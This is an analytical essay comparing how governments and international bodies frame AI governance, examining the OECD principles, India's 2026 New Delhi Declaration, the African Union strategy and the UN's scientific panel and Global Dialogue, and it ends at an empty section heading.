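# What governments want from AI governance: welfare, multilateral coordination, existential risk and strategic leadership compared

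## Four reasons for governing AI, and how to compare them

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, standards and institutions through which governments, companies and international organisations steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most large governments now have an AI policy, but they give different reasons for it. Indian ministers speak mainly of spreading the technology's benefits, while United Nations officials emphasise giving every state a part in writing the rules. British ministers focus on keeping people in control of very capable systems, and American officials on staying ahead of China. China's leaders and the European Union's institutions each give a different mix of these reasons. Yet governments keep signing joint texts, which raises the question of whether they share goals or only use the same terms.

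### What a framing is

A framing is the account a government gives of why AI matters, and it determines what counts as the problem and as a solution. The idea comes from the study of political communication, where Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text to promote a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. For example, American journalists during the cold war treated civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause and American support for the other side as the remedy.

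Entman also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by how many people would die, with 400 deaths under the certain option, only 22 percent chose it.

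The parallel with governments is imperfect because Kahneman and Tversky's subjects saw two descriptions of the same options, while governments also disagree about values and about facts, such as how soon AI could escape human control, if ever. A difference in framing between two governments may therefore come from wording, beliefs or interests, and readers can rarely tell which from a published strategy.

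### The four framings

In a welfare-centred framing, AI matters because it can improve lives, and the main problem is unequal access and benefit. Officials call the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and institutions the AI divide. The usual remedy is capacity-building, which means money, training and infrastructure that help a country develop, use and govern AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) compared African governments' national AI strategies and found an emphasis on development in every one it examined. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety was uneven and mostly concerned near-term risks.

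A multilateral framing is based on the fact that AI crosses borders. On this view, the main problem is the lack of common rules and of a forum where every state can help make them. The favoured policies are treaties, United Nations bodies, shared scientific assessments and compatible national rules. The framing is mostly about who should make the rules, so a government can combine it with almost any view of what the rules should be. Its weaknesses are that agreement is slow and that a text needing every government's consent tends to go no further than the least willing one will accept.

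The existential-risk argument for governing AI is that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The main concern is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The best-known statement of this argument, which leading AI scientists and executives signed in 2023, is quoted in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how accounts of AI risk shape policy, people who hold this view push for global containment and for technical research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Governments that share the concern tend to favour testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before companies release it.

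Governments that seek strategic leadership see AI as decisive for economic and military power, and their main concern is falling behind a rival. They usually favour innovation over new rules, so they fund research, chips and energy, regulate lightly at home, and sometimes restrict what the rival can buy. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, notes that American governments also invested heavily in technology after fears of Soviet supremacy in space in the late 1950s and of Japanese supremacy in the 1980s. The economist Paul Krugman objected in 1994 that countries do not compete as companies do, and that one country can gain from another's advances. His objection seems strong for trade but much weaker for military power, which depends on a country's strength relative to its rivals.

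None of the four framings fully covers the protection of people's rights against harms from AI systems already in use. *The Stories We Govern By* identifies a group of scholars who reject speculation about the future and concentrate on surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias in these systems. This protection is central to European law, and governments elsewhere include it under welfare or common rules.

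### Priorities, not types of state

Few governments frame AI governance in only one way. Ulnicane examined AI policy documents from governments, international organisations, consultancies and civil society, and found promises of both economic growth and answers to problems such as poor health and climate change, but no discussion of whether the two aims were compatible. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, cites work describing China's approach as combining economic development, international competition, social governance and ethical debate.

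Sorting countries into "safety states" and "development states" would therefore be misleading. Governments differ in how they rank their reasons, and the ranking becomes visible only when two reasons conflict. For example, a government can easily promise both safety and leadership until a safety test would delay an important model by three months, when it has to choose between them.

A single document is also a poor guide to that order. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions and argues for looking at all of each one's measures together. The European Union and South Korea rely mainly on comprehensive AI statutes. The United States relies on executive action and existing agencies, and the United Kingdom asks the regulators of each sector to apply common principles. A development strategy may provide money without giving anyone a right to enforce,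 and a detailed voluntary framework may change what companies do even though they can choose whether to comply.

### The instruments

Much confusion about AI governance comes from treating every announcement as a rule. Six kinds of instrument are common, and they differ in whom they bind and who can enforce them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration: a political text that governments sign | Nobody in law; signatories stake their reputation | Nobody; critics can point to a broken promise |
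| Voluntary company pledge: a firm's public promise, for instance to test its models | The firm, by its own choice | Usually nobody, unless the promise misled customers or investors in a way the law forbids |
| Technical standard: a common specification for building, testing or managing a system | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | Auditors and contract partners; regulators where a law requires compliance |
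| Statute: a law that a legislature passes | The people, firms or public bodies it covers | That jurisdiction's regulators and courts |
| Treaty: an agreement between states under international law | States that have consented to be bound, usually by ratifying it | Other parties, through whatever procedure the treaty provides |
| Export control: a rule requiring a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad | Exporters, and sometimes foreign firms that resell or use the goods | The government that made the rule, through refusals, fines and prosecution |

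Treaties on AI are rare. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a survey by a group that campaigns for AI rules, describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as the first legally binding one and reports that 41 countries had endorsed it in 2024. Endorsing a treaty is easier than ratifying it, and countries are normally bound only once they ratify. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary scheme in which developers of advanced AI report how they manage risk. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* is about these reports.

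Several of the declarations come from a series of AI summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it produced the Bletchley Declaration. South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025. India hosted the summit that produced the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

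### Five questions for any text

Because framings overlap and instruments differ so much in force, a fair comparison has to put the same questions to every government:

1. What problem does it name?
2. Whom does it want to benefit or protect?
3. Who must act?
4. By what instrument?
5. What does the government give up for it, in money, speed or freedom of action?

The last question is the most useful for distinguishing a government's priorities from its rhetoric, because a government can name any number of problems but can fund work on only some of them.

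### A worked case: the OECD and G20 AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles make a good first test because governments with very different politics have accepted them in some form. The OECD's council adopted them on 22 May 2019, and AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the original signatories as the organisation's 36 members at the time and six other countries. Less than three weeks later, ministers of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, India and Russia, met in Tsukuba, Japan, and attached principles drawn from the OECD's to their own statement. The G20 text mattered because neither China nor India was among the 46 countries that OECD (2024) listed as adhering to the original as of December 2023.

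The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles for trustworthy AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also recommends that governments invest in research, foster the data and infrastructure that AI needs, shape policy that enables its use, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally.

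The drafters feared that people would not adopt AI they could not trust, and they also listed inequality, disruption of the labour market and threats to democracy, privacy and security as problems. Welfare appears in the principle on inclusive growth, multilateralism in the recommendation on cooperation, and even competition in the preamble, where the drafters hoped to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The OECD calls the principles complementary and wants readers to take them as a whole, so in practice the signatories do not have to rank them.

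Existential risk is the reason least reflected in the OECD's AI principles. In May 2024 the OECD's members added a provision for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour. The G20's 2019 annex has no such provision. The addition would cover a system that was escaping human control, but it would also cover a faulty warehouse robot. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article that gives its writers' own views on the update, explains that the principles address "tangible AI risks" such as cyberattacks and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the organisation studies by other means. A government that regards loss of control as the main danger would dispute that distinction.

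The intended beneficiaries are "people and the planet", with particular mention of under-represented groups, workers and small firms. The G20 ministers also gave special attention to developing countries. Neither group of governments settled whose interests should come first when they conflict, or how much each beneficiary should receive. Some of the shared wording also hides deep differences between governments. In G20 (2019), ministers from China, Russia and Saudi Arabia joined those from the United States and Europe in supporting a principle that developers and operators of AI should respect human rights and democratic values. The annex gives examples, such as privacy and non-discrimination, but no test of whether anyone has complied.

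The G20 ministers "supported" the five principles, which mainly place duties on "AI actors", the organisations and people who build, deploy or operate AI. They only "took note" of the five recommendations, which place duties on governments. In diplomatic language, taking note of a text acknowledges it without endorsing it. At a later meeting, G20 digital economy ministers supported both the principles and the recommendations, but they promised to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", according to Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. That wording leaves each government free to keep its own ranking of the reasons for governing AI.

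The OECD deliberately chose a recommendation for AI, which carries a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best, rather than a decision, which legally binds all members except those that abstain. The G20 ministers described their version as non-binding in their statement. The OECD monitors progress instead of enforcing the recommendation. It collects national policies in a public database and now publishes an index of progress on the five recommendations to governments, although it warns that the index is neither a ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation. The one modest sanction is that a country must adhere to the recommendation before it can join the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body for AI cooperation, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

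Governments gave up very little. They accepted no budget, deadline or prohibition, and much of the text uses verbs such as "consider" and "encourage". *Evolving with innovation* defends this lightness by arguing that it lets countries with different cultures and economies adapt the principles at a manageable pace. That is a reasonable defence of how so many governments came to agree, but the same looseness makes the agreement hard to use. In the OECD's survey for its 2024 report, the main difficulty among adherents that reported any was turning such general principles into practical measures. Several added that managing the risks would take further steps, such as regulation. The report also counts 41 adherents with a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. It finds that most of the strategies match the principles, which is unsurprising given how broad the principles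 are.

The firmest result so far is a shared definition of an "AI system". The OECD reports that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both adopted the wording it revised in November 2023. The OECD recommendation containing that definition is not binding, but the definition now helps determine which systems the Act and the convention cover.

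## India: AI for the welfare of all

The Indian government argues that AI needs governing because it can raise living standards, but most of the world may get little of the benefit. It made this argument to other governments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first of the AI summits to be held in a developing country. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000 people, with delegations from more than 100 countries. Britain had capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the opening session that Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted to "democratise" AI, deploy it at scale and make it accessible to all.

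### The New Delhi Declaration

The summit's main diplomatic result was the New Delhi Declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) publishes with a list of endorsers. It opens with a Sanskrit motto, translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", from which the signatories conclude that AI's promise is best realised only when humanity shares its benefits. They name access as the problem, because countries need connectivity, digital infrastructure and affordable AI resources before they can develop or use AI for their citizens.

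The rest of the declaration has seven pillars, which India called Chakras (Sanskrit for "wheels"). Each contains a general statement and one or more initiatives.

| Pillar | What the signatories agreed | Attached initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | All countries need affordable access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI (noted) |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption and open-source applications can drive development | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses (noted) |
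| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks matter | Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note (recognised) |
| Science | Better access to research infrastructure can spread the use of AI in science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions (noted) |
| Access for social empowerment | International collaboration can help people gain knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging good practice (noted) |
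| Human capital | Workers, students and officials need AI skills | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook (noted) |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI systems should use less energy, because demand is growing | Guiding principles (recognised) and an infrastructure playbook (noted) |

The words in brackets matter because taking note of an initiative falls short of endorsing it. The Charter, for example, is the initiative closest to India's central aim because it concerns access to the basic resources for building AI. The declaration's signatories only took note of it. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and organisations that endorsed the Charter itself. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. No government promised money, chips or data to another, and none accepted a deadline.

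The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul text, six in the Paris text and none in New Delhi's. The summit's working group on safety was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration's corresponding pillar is "Secure and Trusted AI". The group also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", while the declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose.

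Replacing "safety" with "security" narrows the subject. In AI policy, security usually means protection against attack and deliberate misuse, while safety also covers accidents, unreliable systems and loss of control. The signatories' only direct remark on dangers was that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) links this remark to misinformation, surveillance and new pathogens, but the signatories named none of them.

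The declaration mentions national sovereignty once, in the preamble, where the signatories promise to work towards shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". The passage on the Charter adds respect for national laws. AI sovereignty can mean a state's freedom to set its own rules or its ability to run AI on systems it controls. The declaration protects the freedom to set rules, but offers little beyond voluntary cooperation to countries that can't run AI on systems they control.

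### A settled text and a growing list

Governments had finished negotiating the wording before the summit began. On 10 February the secretariat of the EU Council, where member governments meet, sent delegations a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final version makes no substantive changes to that draft. It corrects slips such as "complimentarily", adds a comma, drops the placeholder for the number of countries and fills in the list of endorsers. Any concessions that made the text acceptable to so many governments must therefore date from before 10 February. After that, only the signatures remained to be collected, and India's government delayed publication by a day, to Saturday 21 February, to gather more.

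The first announcement listed 86 countries and two organisations as endorsers. The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency that finances farming in poor regions. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February. Colombia joined last, and the foreign ministry now lists 92 endorsers, of which 90 are countries. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

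The list is politically broad, including every member of the G7 group of rich democracies as well as China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Its coverage is weaker in the part of the world that India most wanted to speak for. Only 12 African countries endorsed the declaration, and neither South Africa nor Nigeria is among them. Both had signed the Paris statement a year earlier, as had the African Union Commission, which is also missing. Argentina, Turkey and Pakistan are absent too. Absence does not necessarily mean refusal, since four governments joined late.

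### Why the United States and the United Kingdom signed

At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has much in common with New Delhi's. Its first priority is access to AI, and it too covers skills, energy and trust. The two differ mostly in what the Paris signatories linked these aims to.

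They wanted AI to be "human rights based", and listed gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection among the questions for global reflection. They linked their work to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030, and wanted to avoid concentration in AI markets. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a United Nations Global Dialogue on AI governance and a United Nations scientific panel. New Delhi's signatories referred only to "existing international and other initiatives", and left out human rights, gender and market concentration. They still raised concerns about energy, but in terms of efficiency and affordable systems.

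The American government declined to explain its refusal in Paris, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation in a speech at the summit.

A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, repeated that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) does not explain why the United States endorsed the declaration, but it argues that frameworks safeguarding the public interest are necessary to earn people's trust. The declaration's passage on security is almost the same in content, combining voluntary, industry-led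 measures with policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, also noted that this passage fits the administration's positions well. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration opposes binding rules and new international bodies.

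That reading is plausible, but a simpler one is that India's text left out what American officials reportedly objected to. The signature also came in the same week as a separate US-India declaration, signed on 20 February, that promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said after Paris that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found it difficult to identify exactly what the government disagreed with. The New Delhi text has less on global governance than the Paris one, and its passage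 on security is vague, so both British objections seem to apply to it more strongly.

Britain's stated purpose had changed. Before the New Delhi summit, the UK government (2026) said it would use the event to promote AI's benefits for growth, jobs and public services, and the declaration suits that purpose well. Britain also took the same side as the United States at both summits, so the alliance may have mattered more than the declarations' wording, though this is an inference from the two summits.

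India's position also changed. At the Paris summit, which he co-hosted, Modi called for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. When India was the host, it accepted a text that did not mention risks and gained the American, British and Russian signatures that France had failed to get. It seems to have preferred more signatories to a stronger text.

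The signatories could sign the Leaders' Declaration without agreeing on what it meant. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI on the same day that the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as a way to strengthen such governance.

### Welfare in India's own policy

India's main public programme for AI is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a five-year budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly 1.25 billion dollars, or less than a dollar per person). The largest share pays for computing power. The government contracts with private providers for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and subsidises the price for startups, researchers and students. By late 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 GPUs at about 65 rupees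 (under a dollar) an hour. At the summit, India set a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026.

This spending on access supports India's claim to put access first, but it directly benefits people who build AI. A farmer gains only if someone uses the cheap computing to make an affordable tool that works in the farmer's language. Brookings points to India's large public digital systems and its work across 22 languages as advantages, and considers making such tools a more realistic aim than building every layer of AI technology at home.

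The private investment announced at the summit was far larger and mostly served other purposes. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that Vaishnaw expected more than 200 billion dollars over two years. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) gave over 250 billion for infrastructure and 20 billion for advanced-technology companies. These totals need caution because the pledges cover different periods. The conglomerate Reliance and its telecom arm promised 110 billion dollars over seven years, and the Adani Group 100 billion for data centres by 2035, so most of either sum could arrive long after the two-year period the minister gave.

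Google's programmes for AI in government and in science, two of the pledges closest to public welfare, were worth $30 million each. Large data centres could still help ordinary users by making computing cheaper, and Reliance's chairman named the cost of computing as the main obstacle to adoption. But the data centres will also need water and electricity that other people use. One essay in the Carnegie India collection argues that the government should set sustainability conditions now, because adding them after construction would be harder.

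India regulates AI lightly. The AI governance guidelines that its electronics ministry issued in November 2025 recommend relying on existing laws for now, without a separate AI statute. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", but another is about safety, and the guidelines give India's AI Safety Institute a role in testing and research. The government evidently does not object to the word "safety" at home, so the declaration probably omits it more to attract signatures than because of any Indian doctrine.

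The government is stricter about harms its citizens already face. Days before the summit, the same ministry ordered social media platforms to remove AI-generated content that authorities had flagged as problematic, according to the German broadcaster DW. Such an order can protect people from faked images, but it also gives officials considerable power over speech, and the declaration does not address how a government should use that power.

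India also has motives other than welfare. During the summit week it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure semiconductor supplies and counter Chinese AI efforts, even though China endorsed the summit declaration. In November 2026 India and Australia joined eight other countries in another American-led declaration, on protecting the technologies, infrastructure and supply chains that AI depends on, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). These commitments fit a strategic-leadership framing better than a welfare one. They may also serve welfare, since India cannot offer cheap computing without a secure supply of chips, but they make it harder for India to present itself as a neutral intermediary between the major AI powers.

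### The African Union's strategy

African governments started from a similar position with fewer resources. Ministers from the African Union's member states endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, a year and a half before the New Delhi summit. The strategy has five areas of work: benefiting from AI, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment, and cooperating within Africa and beyond. Its priority uses are in fields such as farming, health and education, and its first tasks include setting up national strategies and the institutions to carry them out.

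The African strategy treats protection from harm as part of development. It raises concerns about biased systems, job losses, and models trained on data that barely includes African languages and cultures. On this view, a diagnostic tool that works badly for African patients is a failure of both safety and welfare. The New Delhi signatories treated safety and welfare separately and said little about safety.

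The African Union's strategy is hard to carry out. India's government can buy computing power for its own researchers, but the African Union depends on its members to turn the strategy into laws and budgets, and many of them have little money for either. The strategy therefore relies on outside investors and on capacity-building, which the United Nations has also taken up. The New Delhi initiatives could help African governments if they brought in money or computing power, but they are voluntary and mostly offer information about what has worked elsewhere.

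### Whether the summit pushed safety aside

Critics of the summit argued that India had turned a forum on dangerous AI into a trade fair. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the American signature revealed an agenda that was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, told Nolan that delegates in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but none of this reached the official outcome. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) complained that the declaration set out principles but no means of holding governments to them.

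The companies' promises support the criticism. At Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies made voluntary commitments on the safety of frontier AI. At New Delhi, 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, agreed instead to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), the statistics should give governments evidence about jobs, skills and productivity. Both commitments are useful, but neither would reveal whether a model could help someone make a weapon or resist its developers' control.

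Defenders of India's approach reply that the earlier summits reflected the worries of the few countries that build frontier models. For most governments, the pressing questions are whether their citizens can use AI at all, whether it works in their languages and whether it treats them fairly. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that the summit had made it credible to talk about happiness, welfare and flourishing (*World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, 2026). Singh and colleagues argue that development is by itself a legitimate basis for cooperation on AI, and that countries need not settle the safety questions first.

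There is also a practical argument for this order of priorities. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser extent China, that other governments have little leverage over it. A government with no frontier company can still train nurses to use a diagnostic system, or refuse to buy one that fails in the local language. Yet its people would suffer from a serious accident as much as anyone else, without having a say in preventing it. Such governments might therefore want more discussion of frontier risks at summits, where they can at least question those who have control.

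The reply is a better defence of India's choice of subject than of the declaration. If everyday harms are the safety questions for most countries, a welfare text should deal with them, but this one contains nothing on discrimination, fraud, surveillance or the safety of children. On work, it proposes retraining but doesn't mention that jobs may disappear. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for a discussion of job losses. These are a serious matter for India, whose large software industry does work that AI systems increasingly do.

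Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for AI safety, was more hopeful than most of the critics. He told AFP that the voluntary commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them to develop binding ones.

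## The United Nations: a place for every state

United Nations officials see exclusion as the main problem with AI governance. According to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to AI's effects have had the least say. India responded to a similar complaint by holding a summit in New Delhi and offering a text for willing governments to endorse. The UN created two bodies that belong to all 193 member states, including those that build no AI and those that did not endorse the New Delhi text.

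### Two new bodies and their limits

In September 2024, governments decided to create the bodies as part of the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation. Working out the details took almost another year. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called it a timely and substantive step when consensus is elusive.

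The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publish one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

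The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its stated purpose combines multilateral and welfare-centred framings, since governments are to discuss cooperation so that AI can serve the Sustainable Development Goals and narrow digital divides.

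The member states' resolution gives neither body any power over states or companies, so neither can inspect a model, demand data from a company or penalise anyone. The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its members can describe the evidence on mandatory safety testing but cannot tell governments to require such testing. The Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and ends with a summary that its two co-chairs write. Neither body may deal with military AI. The Panel takes this to rule out autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

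Governments also committed very little money to these bodies. In the resolution, they asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited voluntary donations for other costs, such as travel for delegates from poorer countries.

The consensus lasted less than six months. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, demanded a recorded vote and described both bodies as an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday, an American newspaper. The other 72 members did not vote, so support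 was well short of universal.

Supporters of the Panel wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, stressed that they should be fairly included in shaping AI governance. Britain was more concerned with whether people would trust the Panel's science.

### What respondents asked for

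Before the first Dialogue, the UN invited governments, organisations and individuals to send written views. It received 1,532 submissions by the deadline of 30 April 2026. The form in the OECD (2026) submission lists the seven subjects that the resolution sets for the Dialogue, including safety, capacity-building, human rights and open-source software. Respondents could choose up to four as priorities "for urgent action and active engagement".

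The ITU reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic and cultural implications. The ITU did not give the margins, so the gap between governments and the other groups could be wide or narrow.

Governments may have chosen safety less often for reasons other than caring less about it than their citizens do. Most UN members are developing countries, so any count that treats governments equally will lean towards what those countries need. Respondents were also choosing where they wanted to engage, and a government might look to the UN for help with training and computing power while leaving the testing of frontier models to its own experts. Since respondents could pick four subjects, many governments that chose such help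 may have chosen safety as well. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" also covers both biased lending systems and loss of control, so the other groups' preference for safety cannot count as support for an existential-risk framing.

The larger limitation is that respondents selected themselves. Organisations that follow UN processes are far more likely to write in, so the submissions are not a representative sample of the public, of companies or even of governments. They are useful for finding out which arguments engaged groups make and where those groups differ, but not how many people hold a view. The ITU described the wish to continue the process as an area of consensus because respondents asked for it in more than 500 submissions. That is about a third of the total, and it comes from people who had already chosen to participate.

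Many participants worried that the Geneva meeting would produce only talk. IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia, reported that participants in one consultation did not want the meeting to be limited to abstract debate, and suggested working groups or other follow-up before the 2027 meeting. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had already warned against two days of scripted national statements.

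### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its more than 3,000 participants included delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers and six heads of state or government. By comparison, 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although sending a delegation commits a government to much less than endorsing a text.

The United Nations had grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes for the meeting. Afterwards the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. Three of these areas closely match themes of the meeting.

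| Theme | Subjects from the resolution | Convergence that the co-chairs observed |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI holds significant promise, provided people weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models | Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential |
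| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatible approaches to governance | None on safety |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the AI life cycle |

The fourth area of convergence is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform". One would expect this conclusion from two UN ambassadors. The same item mentions "interoperable approaches", which is as close as the list comes to the safety theme.

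Safety is not on the list, although most non-governmental groups had ranked it first. Delegations may have disagreed about it, or the co-chairs may have preferred subjects nobody would object to. The list doesn't show which, because it contains the co-chairs' own observations and governments did not negotiate it. For the same reason, governments are free to ignore any of its four points.

Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that adds to chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of these prohibitions is among the areas of convergence. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* also urged member states to define capacity-building to include the capacity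 to protect human rights as well as technical skills.

In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge and a network for capacity-building, and pressed for a Global Fund for AI. The fund would matter most to poorer countries, but his call for it did not itself provide any money. The UN also displayed more than 350 "commitments, announcements and initiatives" from governments and other groups. The display was open to existing projects as well as new ones, so the total is a poor measure of what the Dialogue itself achieved.

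Smaller groups found it easier to be specific. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes French-led talks in which advanced economies made commitments on child safety, including age-appropriate AI systems and coordinated action against AI-generated abuse material. In Geneva, views converged on the point that the protection of children "must be considered".

### The Panel's preliminary report

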